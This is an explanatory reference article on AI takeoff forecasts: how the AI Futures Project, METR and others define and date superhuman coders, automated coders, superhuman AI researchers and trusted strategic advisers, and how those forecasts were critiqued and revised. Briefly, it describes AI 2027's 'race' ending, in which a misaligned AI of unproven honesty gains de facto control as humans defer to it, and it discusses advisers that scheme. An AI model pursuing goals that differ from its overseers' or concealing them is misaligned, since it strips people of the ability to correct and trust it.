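# When AI takeoff scenarios expect superhuman coders, AI researchers and trusted strategic advisers

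## The three milestones and the forecasts that date them

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability in key kinds of work to far beyond it. Since 2023, several research groups have described how this might happen, some through stories with dates and others through probabilities spread over many dates. Three milestones matter most for comparing these accounts: AI that can do all the coding in AI research, AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers, and AI that leaders can rely on for strategic advice. Forecasters have defined the first two in detail and dated them, but have done neither for the third.

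Most of the accounts start with AI research because AI that helps build better AI speeds up its own improvement. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) concentrates on software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to produce at scale. In this forecast, takeoff begins when AI takes over coding and ends at superintelligence. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, starts takeoff later in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which treats everything up to the automation of research as "timelines" and only what follows as takeoff. Published takeoff lengths are therefore comparable only if they share a starting point.

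### Scenarios, forecasts and the year 2027

A scenario is a dated story of one possible future, while a forecast gives probabilities over many. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, follows a fictional company from mid-2025 into a takeoff in 2027, with superintelligence arriving that December. The accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that AI automates coding in March 2027 and gives a median of April 2028 for superintelligence, with an 80% range from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

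Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true as written. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said the team committed to one specific guess about its fictional AI's goals while giving that guess perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Always choosing the most likely next step also makes a scenario less realistic, because it leaves out unlikely events. If some wild event has a 3% chance each month, a writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include one, although the chance of at least one over three years is about two in three. Single events in a scenario therefore deserve little weight, but the spacing of the milestones deserves more, because Lifland says the takeoff forecast informed it.

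The year in the title has caused a lot of confusion. The modal year is the most likely year for an event, and the median is the date by which the chance that it has happened reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%. Forecasts of AI milestones tend to have this lopsided shape because a milestone can take decades longer than expected but cannot arrive before the forecast is made.

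When the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, the group considered 2027 the single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median at the time as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. The team kept the 2027 date because changing it would have been annoying and because Kokotajlo still thought that year the most likely. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story for a wide audience, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

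After the group published a new model in December 2025, several newspapers, including the Guardian, compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's output and reported a delay. There was a delay, but measured by comparing medians, Kokotajlo's date had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. It has since moved earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

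Most of the dates depend on conditions of that kind. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumes no catastrophe and no slowdown by governments or companies. It dates the moment when the leading company has the system internally, which may be months before anyone outside sees it. Other writers use "timelines" to mean something else. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes between when a capability arrives, when it first affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

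The main publications are these:

- 2023: Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model
- Early 2025: GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, and scenarios by the writers L Rudolf L and Josh C
- April 2025: *AI 2027*, with its *Timelines Forecast* and *Takeoff Forecast*
- Later in 2025: Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*
- December 31, 2025: AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025)
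- February 10, 2026: METR's simpler timelines model
- February 12, 2026: Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026)
- April 2, 2026: AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)
- Mid-2026: the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*
- August 16, 2026: Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)
- November 5, 2026: METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)
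- November 10, 2026: Lifland and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update*

More than half of these come from one small group, so agreement among them counts for less than the length of the list suggests.

### How the forecasters define the milestones

Davidson's model and GATE tracked the share of research tasks that AI could do, from 20% up to 100%. The AI Futures Project replaced this continuous measure with named milestones.

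A superhuman coder (SC) does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and in many copies. Lifland and Jurkovic require that a company, using 5% of its computing budget, could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and that each agent finishes coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 1,000 research engineers would have 30,000 agents, with the combined coding output of 900,000 copies of its best engineer. Coding includes implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

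In December 2025 the AI Futures Project switched to an easier headline milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). An AC working alone, on 5% of a company's computing budget, would be as productive as the company's human coders working without AI. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* describes this threshold as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point and keep every engineer, since people and AI together may still be more productive than AI alone.

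SC therefore requires an enormous surplus, while AC requires only parity. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, still calls SC "somewhat stronger" than AC, which makes sense if the surplus follows soon after parity. In April 2025, Lifland's median estimate for the step to SC-level cost and speed was about seven months of progress at the 2024 pace, but the 80% range ran from one month to four years.

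A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher. Beyond coding, this requires research taste, which is skill at choosing which research questions and experiments are worth pursuing and at interpreting their results. Kokotajlo and Lifland originally gave SAR the same thirtyfold speed and thirtyfold numbers as SC. The December 2025 definition drops both. It requires an AI that, using 1% of the computing budget, can do everything an AC can and match the research taste of a staff in which every researcher is as good as the top one. This bar is lower, so SAR dates forecast in April 2025 and in 2026 refer to different milestones. By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues had also redefined SAR in terms of a choice between automated researchers alone and the best human researchers in the world with no AI.

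Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in virtually all kinds of cognitive work. Under the AI Futures Project's exact definition, a TED-AI with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States. It only needs to handle any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power.

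Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and the definition puts a number on "much". The lead of an ASI over the best human must be twice the lead of the best human over the median professional, in standard deviations:

s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median professional)]

If the best professional in a field is three standard deviations above the median, an ASI is nine above it. On a normal curve, about one person in ten billion billion would be that far above the median, so nobody could check the claim against real people. The forecasters apply the same rule to AI research alone to define the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), an extra step between SAR and ASI.

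Two of the measures that connect these definitions to data are the progress multiplier and coding uplift. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would without. If one week with AI yields as much progress as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work because of AI. It can be much higher than the multiplier because faster coding doesn't shorten the time experiments take to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold and overall progress fivefold.

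Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR measured a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025. Time horizon is the easiest of the three to test and probably the hardest to translate into a milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead are not sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder (AC).

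### The part of the order that is true by definition

Coding is part of AI research, so a system that does the whole research job better than the best human also does the coding. A superhuman coder (SC) therefore arrives either before a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) or at the same time. Kokotajlo and Lifland write this into their definition of SC, which "cannot come after" SAR. Because the order follows from the definitions, the scenarios' agreement on it is not evidence about how AI will develop. Only the length of time between the two milestones is a forecast, and it may be zero. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR or very close to one.

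The definitions don't require AI to master coding before research taste. AI could surpass the best humans at taste first, in which case the superhuman coder (SC) and superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive together once coding caught up. Any gap between the two milestones depends on the empirical claim that coding is easier to automate than research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that coding data is plentiful, and that checking whether code works is easier than judging whether an experiment was worth running.

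The argument also holds only within one set of definitions. An SAR in the later sense need only match human staff at coding, so it could exist before an SC in the April 2025 sense, which requires thirtyfold speed and numbers. TED-AI can hardly come before SAR, since AI research is a cognitive task, but its definition covers only "virtually all" such tasks, so AI research could be an exception.

Neither AI research nor strategic advice, such as advising a president on a treaty, is part of the other, so an AI could in principle become good at either one first.

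### Three tests for a trusted strategic adviser

Writers have not settled on a name for trusted strategic advisers. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* lists "Wise AI Advisors" and "Strategically Superhuman Agents" among the terms in use, and adds one of its own. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* comes closest to setting criteria. It considers handing over to AI systems nearly all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Such systems must not be scheming against people, and they must be aligned, effective at the key tasks, and wise even where feedback is poor or absent. These conditions are sensible, but they include no threshold like 95% of remote jobs, so forecasters have nothing precise to date.

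TED-AI is an imperfect stand-in for a trusted strategic adviser. Strategy is a cognitive task, but an AI could automate 95% of remote jobs and still be a weak adviser to a head of government. The definition also leaves out whether the AI is honest and whether anyone takes its advice.

A usable definition of a trusted strategic adviser has to cover all of this. The following split into three tests is this reference's own:

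- Ability: the AI's strategic advice is at least as good as that of the best human advisers.
- Shown honesty: the people it advises have good evidence that it tells them what it has concluded, including what they or its developer would rather not hear.
- Actual reliance: decision-makers act on the advice in choices that matter.

Strategic ability is hard to score because major strategic decisions are rare and nobody can rerun them. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* sets a lower bar than the ability test. It says developers should defer to AI advisers when the process yields better conclusions than humans would otherwise reach, and that they need to check empirically that it works.

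That check may be the hard part. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, assumes that AI advisers will produce good answers but still worries that validating them might be too hard. There is also reason to doubt an AI's candour about AI development, a subject on which a government would especially need a straight answer. According to *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, developers have an incentive to train away any concerns their systems might have about it.

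People can come to rely on AI advice before AI is capable or honest enough to give good advice. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* points out that if AI speeds up technological change, people may need its advice just to understand what is happening, whether or not the advice is good. Unlike the other milestones, reliance also depends on what people outside the AI company choose to do. A company has a superhuman coder, for example, as soon as the system works internally.

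The AI in the "race" ending of *AI 2027* passes two of the tests and fails one. It is extremely capable, and by 2030 people defer to it so thoroughly that, as Lifland told AXRP, the humans who must formally approve its decisions have little real power. But its goals differ from theirs, and nobody in the story has good evidence that it is honest.

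## How forecasters date full coding automation

Forecasters date full coding automation by picking something they can measure today, guessing its value once AI does all the coding, and extending the trend to that value. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on time horizon until mid-2026 and has since preferred coding uplift. Its forecasters have moved their dates back and forth by several years, and up to the end of 2025 these changes came more from corrections to the method than from news about AI.

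### Extending the time horizon

For the April 2025 model, Lifland and Jurkovic started from the 15-minute horizon that METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80% success. They then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder (SC) would need on the same kind of test. Lifland's median was 10 years of human work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's was a month and a half, with a range from 16 hours to two years.

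Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough on real projects. He raised the figure to 10 years for METR's tests because they give clearer feedback than real work, and because the people METR timed were neither the best in their field nor familiar with the code. Outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew METR's own code to fix problems in it. Jurkovic gave more weight to the fact that the people METR timed would score a horizon of only about 90 minutes. An AI with a one-month horizon might therefore already do large parts of AI research with little human input.

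The forecast also depends on how fast the horizon grows. METR had found that it doubled every 7 months over 2019–2025 but every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, though the second estimate was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with a range from 2.5 to 9.

A working year is 2,000 hours, so going from 15 minutes to 10 years multiplies the horizon by 80,000, which takes a little over 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, that is about six years, so these numbers alone would put SC in about spring 2031. Jurkovic's threshold is about 10 doublings away, which would put SC in late 2028. Yet both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method, mostly because of two further assumptions.

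One is that growth may be faster than exponential. Lifland gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%, and both gave a 10% chance to growth slower than exponential. In the fast case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

With T at 4.5 months, Lifland's 16 doublings take about 37 months if each is shorter than the last, instead of 73, and Jurkovic's 10 take about 29 instead of 45. The argument for shrinking doublings is that someone who can run a one-month project already has most of the skills for a two-month project, such as planning and noticing mistakes, while getting from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may mean learning many unrelated things. Lifland told AXRP that he found this persuasive in April 2025 but saw little evidence for it and knew that many people disagreed, so he gave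 exponential growth the same weight.

The other assumption is that AI speeds up AI research well before it can do all the coding. The model gradually raised the speed of algorithmic progress until, at SC, it reached 8.5 times the normal pace in Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 times in Jurkovic's. Even the "exponential" version of the forecast therefore grows faster than exponentially. One smaller adjustment added about four months for making the agents fast and cheap enough, and another subtracted about one month because companies have new models before the public does. The simulation repeatedly drew most of these numbers at random from their ranges to produce a spread of dates.

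### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which tries to spell out what a time horizon omits. It begins with RE-Bench, a METR test of realistic AI engineering tasks that people had worked on for up to eight hours. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, a score of about 1.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored roughly 0.6, and a curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. The forecasters then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, separate such an AI from a superhuman coder. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates.

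| Ability still missing after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long coding tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| SC-level cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

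The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. These totals are rough, because medians of lopsided ranges don't add up exactly and AI help shortens the calendar time. FutureSearch expected AI to reach month-long tasks sooner than Lifland or Jurkovic did, but expected nearly everything else to take much longer.

The largest difference is in feedback. In RE-Bench, an agent can check its score at any time. AI agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so about three times. FutureSearch took this as a sign that part of the agents' performance came from trying small changes and keeping whatever scored best. This method doesn't work on a vaguely described project with no score.

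| SC arrival: median (80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgment | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The bottom row accounts for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Lifland's overall median is two to three years later than his models' output because, as the AI Futures Project later explained, he thought, correctly, that the models might be wrong or missing something.

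### The 2025 critique and the reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examined the code as well as the write-up and criticised the faster-than-exponential curve. In the formula above, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so even an endless series of doublings takes only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years from any starting point. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the likeliest time for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035. The model also used a fixed 10%, with no range around it.

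The model also did badly when applied to past years. For 2022 it implied a research speed multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic estimated that the tools of 2022–2024 had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

For the second method, titotal found that the simulation never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The forecasters had instead entered their own ranges for the date when AI would match the best humans, which were much wider or earlier than the fitted result. Lifland answered that the curve had "informed" the ranges. The write-up did list the ranges in a table, as titotal acknowledged in a correction, but a reader could easily have thought that the data influenced the forecast more than it did.

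The hardest objection to address is that the data fit very different forecasts. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the past about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other had reached a few months by then. When other plausible scenarios were added, such as a permanent shift to the recent faster pace or a trend that levels off, the dates for superhuman coders ranged from 2026 to 2035, and in one scenario they never arrived.

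The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding errors and replied at length in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). It agreed that many curves fit the data. It also admitted a bug that explained the bad backward run. Halfway to SC, the code had taken the geometric mean of the starting multiplier, 1.1, and the final one, 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the parts above 1:

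1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The code had therefore greatly overestimated how much early AI systems would help. Fixing this made Lifland's median nine months later. A revision in May 2025, prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, had already made it 18 months later, mainly because the first version ignored the fact that software improvements tend to get harder to find. Over the model's first eight months in public, the fixes together moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. They also cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%, which is still a serious possibility.

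The reply conceded nothing about the shape of the curve, and argued that faster-than-exponential growth had deserved more than 45%. METR measures a task's length by how long people need to complete it. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would therefore have an infinite horizon, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches. Lifland and Jurkovic had mentioned this argument in April but doubted it, because METR scores AIs on how often they succeed, not on whether they do better than people, and an AI could outperform every human on thousand-year projects while still failing most of them.

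The reply also addressed the nanosecond test. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. This is a fair answer, but how quickly doublings get easier is still a matter of judgment. Lifland tried to determine the rate by estimating how hard various doublings would be before checking what curve his estimates implied. They implied that the model's curve was too steep at short horizons. His own experience of coding suggested that substantial acceleration would start only with tasks of weeks or months.

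AIs do worse on longer tasks, but if they are catching up with people at long-horizon work, this decline should become less steep over time. Forecasters could look for that change, though Lifland told AXRP that it did not seem to be happening yet.

### Why the December 2025 model gave later dates

The group's AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), still uses METR's trend but relates time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. A forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder (AC) would need, and the trend converts it into an amount of effective compute. The model then estimates when the leading company will have that much, given the growth of its computing power and research staff and the help it gets from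 AI. The model also includes research taste, mainly to date the milestones after AC.

Under this arrangement, the trend can speed up or slow down. If investment in chips slows, effective compute grows more slowly and the AC date moves later. If AI starts doing a lot of the research, the date moves earlier.

To compare the two models fairly, the group ran both on SC with every input at Lifland's median. The old time-horizon model gave January 2027 with faster-than-exponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The new one gave December 2031. That is the source of the "three to five years" by which the group says full coding automation moved. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year version roughly as follows:

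- Two years come from expecting less help from AI before SC, through diminishing returns and lower estimates of the early speedup.
- One year comes from projecting slower growth in computing power and research staff.
- One year comes from counting the computing power that experiments need, where the old model counted only labour.
- One year comes from other revised estimates, mostly about how the time horizon grows.

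Most of the change in the forecast came from the forecasters correcting their arithmetic and adding things they had left out. Only about seven months of it came from AI's 80% time horizon growing more slowly than the old model predicted.

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's personal forecasts changed less than the model's. With Lifland's inputs, the new model put AC in late 2030, but he set his own median later, at mid-2032, to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model gave 2029, and he chose 2030, though part of him thought 2030 was too late because AI coding had improved so much in a year.

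Kokotajlo also tried the model with plain exponential growth. With his other inputs unchanged, this moved AC from 2029 to 2034, a shift as large as the whole revision. Using the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models brought the exponential version back to 2030. He was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend, and worried that METR might have stopped measuring it by 2027 because building longer tasks and timing people on them costs far more. He would most have liked to extrapolate a trend in coding uplift.

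### What changed in April 2026

Before that data appeared, the time-horizon evidence had led forecasters to move their dates earlier. METR had revised its test and measured several new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Futures Project reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and that Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Coding agents had also become much more popular, and the annualized revenue of Anthropic's Claude Code passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

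Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new doubling time. He had no trend to base the one-year requirement on, as he did for the doubling time. By then the forecasters' thresholds, past and present, ranged from Jurkovic's month and a half to Lifland's 10 years, and better measurement of AI would not have shown which was right.

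It is also unclear which time horizon to use. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AIs would succeed half the time on software engineering tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the tasks are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. At a 90% success rate, the same AIs might manage only tasks that take a person hours or days. A threshold of "one year" therefore means little unless the forecast specifies the kind of task and the success rate, and coding at an AI company involves many kinds of task.

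### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made coding uplift the group's preferred guide to when AC will arrive. Uplift gives a more natural threshold for AC than time horizon, because AC is defined by how much AI coders can do compared with human coders, and uplift measures AI's contribution to the same work.

The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves only the part that AI adds. Let U₀ be today's uplift, D the doubling time in months and t the number of months from now. Then

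U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/D)

Setting U(t) equal to the uplift expected at AC and solving for t gives

t = D × log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median values were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The calculation goes like this:

1. The added part is 2 − 1 = 1 today and must reach 20 − 1 = 19.
2. It must therefore grow 19-fold, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings.
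3. At 5 months per doubling, that is about 21 months.
4. Counting from mid-August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

Uplift is forecast to pass 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty, so anyone can test the forecast before AC arrives.

The forecast date depends directly on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's employees put uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. The portion above 1 therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to other researchers who thought growth was slower. If the doubling time is 3.5 months and all else is equal, 4.25 doublings take just under 15 months, and AC arrives in November 2027 instead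 of May 2028.

The uplift required at AC matters much less. Using the full AI Futures Model's value of 32 instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. The gap between Lifland's and Jurkovic's time-horizon thresholds in April 2025 amounted to more than two years at the doubling time they assumed, so the new method has the advantage of being less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

The formula's weak point is its value for today's uplift, the factor by which AI already speeds up work, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study that found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The high value of 4 comes from Anthropic's April 2026 survey, which relied on employees' own impressions, and an earlier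 METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Putting 1.04 into the formula gives the spring of 2030, while 4 gives September 2027, about two and a half years earlier.

In the full model, AI help speeds up the growth of effective compute, and the doubling time of the added part shortens as AI takes over more of the coding. The group also estimated AC dates from time horizon and from the leading AI company's revenue, then combined these with the estimate from uplift, which got the most weight. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date with his inputs. That is mildly reassuring, but he chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously steered towards what they already believed.

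### Automated Coder medians up to August 2026

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reason for the date or the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | New model, with each forecaster adding one to two years to its output |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons; Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon needed for AC |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added to time horizon |

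The April update lists its previous forecasts as late 2029 and early 2032, slightly earlier than the dates in the December post. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder (SC) was 2030 in April 2025, but there is no figure from then for an automated coder (AC). Because AC is the easier milestone, the shift from 2030 for SC to mid-2032 for AC understates how much later he had come to expect coding automation.

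The August dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group had not applied this assumption consistently before. Some of the forecasters were already making it, while the model's documentation implied that they were allowing for slowdowns.

Kokotajlo's 80% range in August ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, forecasting with them for the first time, gave a median of January 2029 and a range from January 2027 to January 2050. The three ranges start within five months of each other. The forecasters disagree mainly about how likely it is that something will hold AI back for decades, which Lifland considers much more likely than Kokotajlo does. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again in November, less than three months later.

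## From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher

In *AI 2027*, the fictional company has a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by August. Unlike with coding, forecasters had no trend to extend for this step, so the five-month gap is based on an argument that Kokotajlo and Lifland make in their takeoff forecast. The forecast gives a median of July 2027 for SAR and an 80% range from March 2027 to March 2028.

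They first estimate how long human researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher without help from AI. They then divide that time by the progress multiplier, which rises as AI gets better at research.

The first step is to imagine a company that has built a superhuman coder (SC) but whose researchers may not use it to speed up their work. The company also hires nobody, buys no chips, and may not train any system with more computing power than it used for the SC, so all the improvement has to come from better algorithms and data. A real company would keep adding chips, so the estimate of how long humans alone would take is somewhat too long.

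### What might separate the two milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four cases, with 80% ranges for the human-only times:

| What the first SC still lacks | Probability | Human-only time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| Training environments that cost no more computing power than the SC's | 25% | 2 years (1–4) |
| Training environments that need much more computing power | 30% | about 5 years (2–15) |
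| A scientific advance | 30% | about 5 years (2–15) |

The 15% reflects how badly people predict which skills will be hard for machines. One version of this, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox, is that computers beat people at chess long before robots could walk across a cluttered room. Skills learned from coding might carry over to research. Or great engineers and scientists might share habits of planning and noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know.

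In the second case, the AI could learn the missing skills but has had no training environment in which to practise them. A training environment is a set of tasks with a way to score each attempt. The company might ask an AI managing a team of SCs to replicate a paper, or to predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it. It could also ask an AI whose training data ends six months ago which lines of research have succeeded since. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that human engineers would need one to four years to design, build and test such environments.

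The third case is the same, except that the practice takes a lot of computing power. Learning to run research might take big projects in which teams of agents work for the equivalent of years, whereas a superhuman coder could learn from medium-sized coding projects lasting months. With its computing power fixed, the company would have to wait for algorithms efficient enough to make the training feasible.

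In the last case, no amount of the existing kind of practice is enough. Scientists may need to learn quickly from little data in a way that coders don't, and this ability may depend more on the AI's basic design than on its training tasks. Research is also harder to grade than code, perhaps so much harder that it requires new training methods. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such an obstacle to last years but not decades, because AI has overcome similar ones before. For example, game-playing AI advanced within a decade from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, which learns from far less data.

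They also point out that most obstacles serious enough to rule out an SAR in 2027 would probably have ruled out an SC that year too. The estimate therefore fits if coding is automated early, but could be too short if that happens late.

Without the first case, the weighted geometric mean of the other three medians is 3.8 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland use four years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. These numbers are guesses, and elsewhere in the same forecast they give the top of that range as 20 years.

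### How four years become four months

Kokotajlo and Lifland put the progress multiplier at 5 when the SC arrives and at 25 when the SAR does. Work that would take humans alone four years would take 0.8 years at a constant 5x and 0.16 years at a constant 25x. The time needed falls between these two figures because the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 along the way, exponentially in their simulation.

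Suppose the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each equal step towards SAR. If H is the human-only time, m₁ the multiplier at the start and m₂ the multiplier at the end, then

calendar time = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For four years this gives 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / ln 5 ≈ 0.4 years, or just under five months. Climbing from 5x to 25x therefore has about the same effect as a constant 10x. The two-year case takes about two and a half months, and the five-year cases take about six.

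The 15% chance of no gap lowers the overall median further, to 0.3 years (a little under four months) in the simulation, with a 90th percentile of 0.95 years. The four forecasters from FutureSearch, who also supplied estimates for coding, had an aggregate median of 0.55 years and an upper estimate of 2.1 years. Their median date for SAR was October 2027.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the simulation varies the human-only time but keeps the multipliers fixed. Its range is therefore too narrow. Halving both multipliers would double every gap, so the forecast depends as much on the multipliers of 5 and 25 as on the four-year estimate of human-only time.

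### Why coding 100 times faster speeds up research only fivefold

The hundredfold gain in coding comes from the SC's thirtyfold speed, plus an allowance for its numbers and skill. But coding is only part of research. If coding took half of a project's time, doing it 100 times faster would make the whole project almost twice as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland get from 2x to 5x by asking how a company would reorganise its research once coding took almost no time. Suppose its most valuable team has 20% of the computing power. Today, giving that team all the computing power might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With SCs, the next experiment would be ready soon after the last one finished, so the team could use all the chips and go about five times as fast. The company could do this for whichever project mattered most at the time.

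| Effect of SCs on research | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Moving computing power to the most urgent project | 1.5–3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2–2 |
| Catching bugs early and stopping experiments once the result is clear | 1.2–2 |
| Testing more things in each experiment | 1.1–1.5 |
| Copies of one AI sharing the same blind spots | 0.8–1 |

Multiplying these factors gives about 5.8, with a 90% range from 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5, partly out of caution because the same method, extended to the SAR, gave a multiplier of 417, which they found too high to believe.

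For the SAR they relied on two other methods. One imagines every researcher working 30 times as fast with the same chips, so that each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Six AI safety researchers were polled on how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading AI companies, whose work needs more chips, and extrapolated to about 22% for a thirtieth. The calculation then goes like this:

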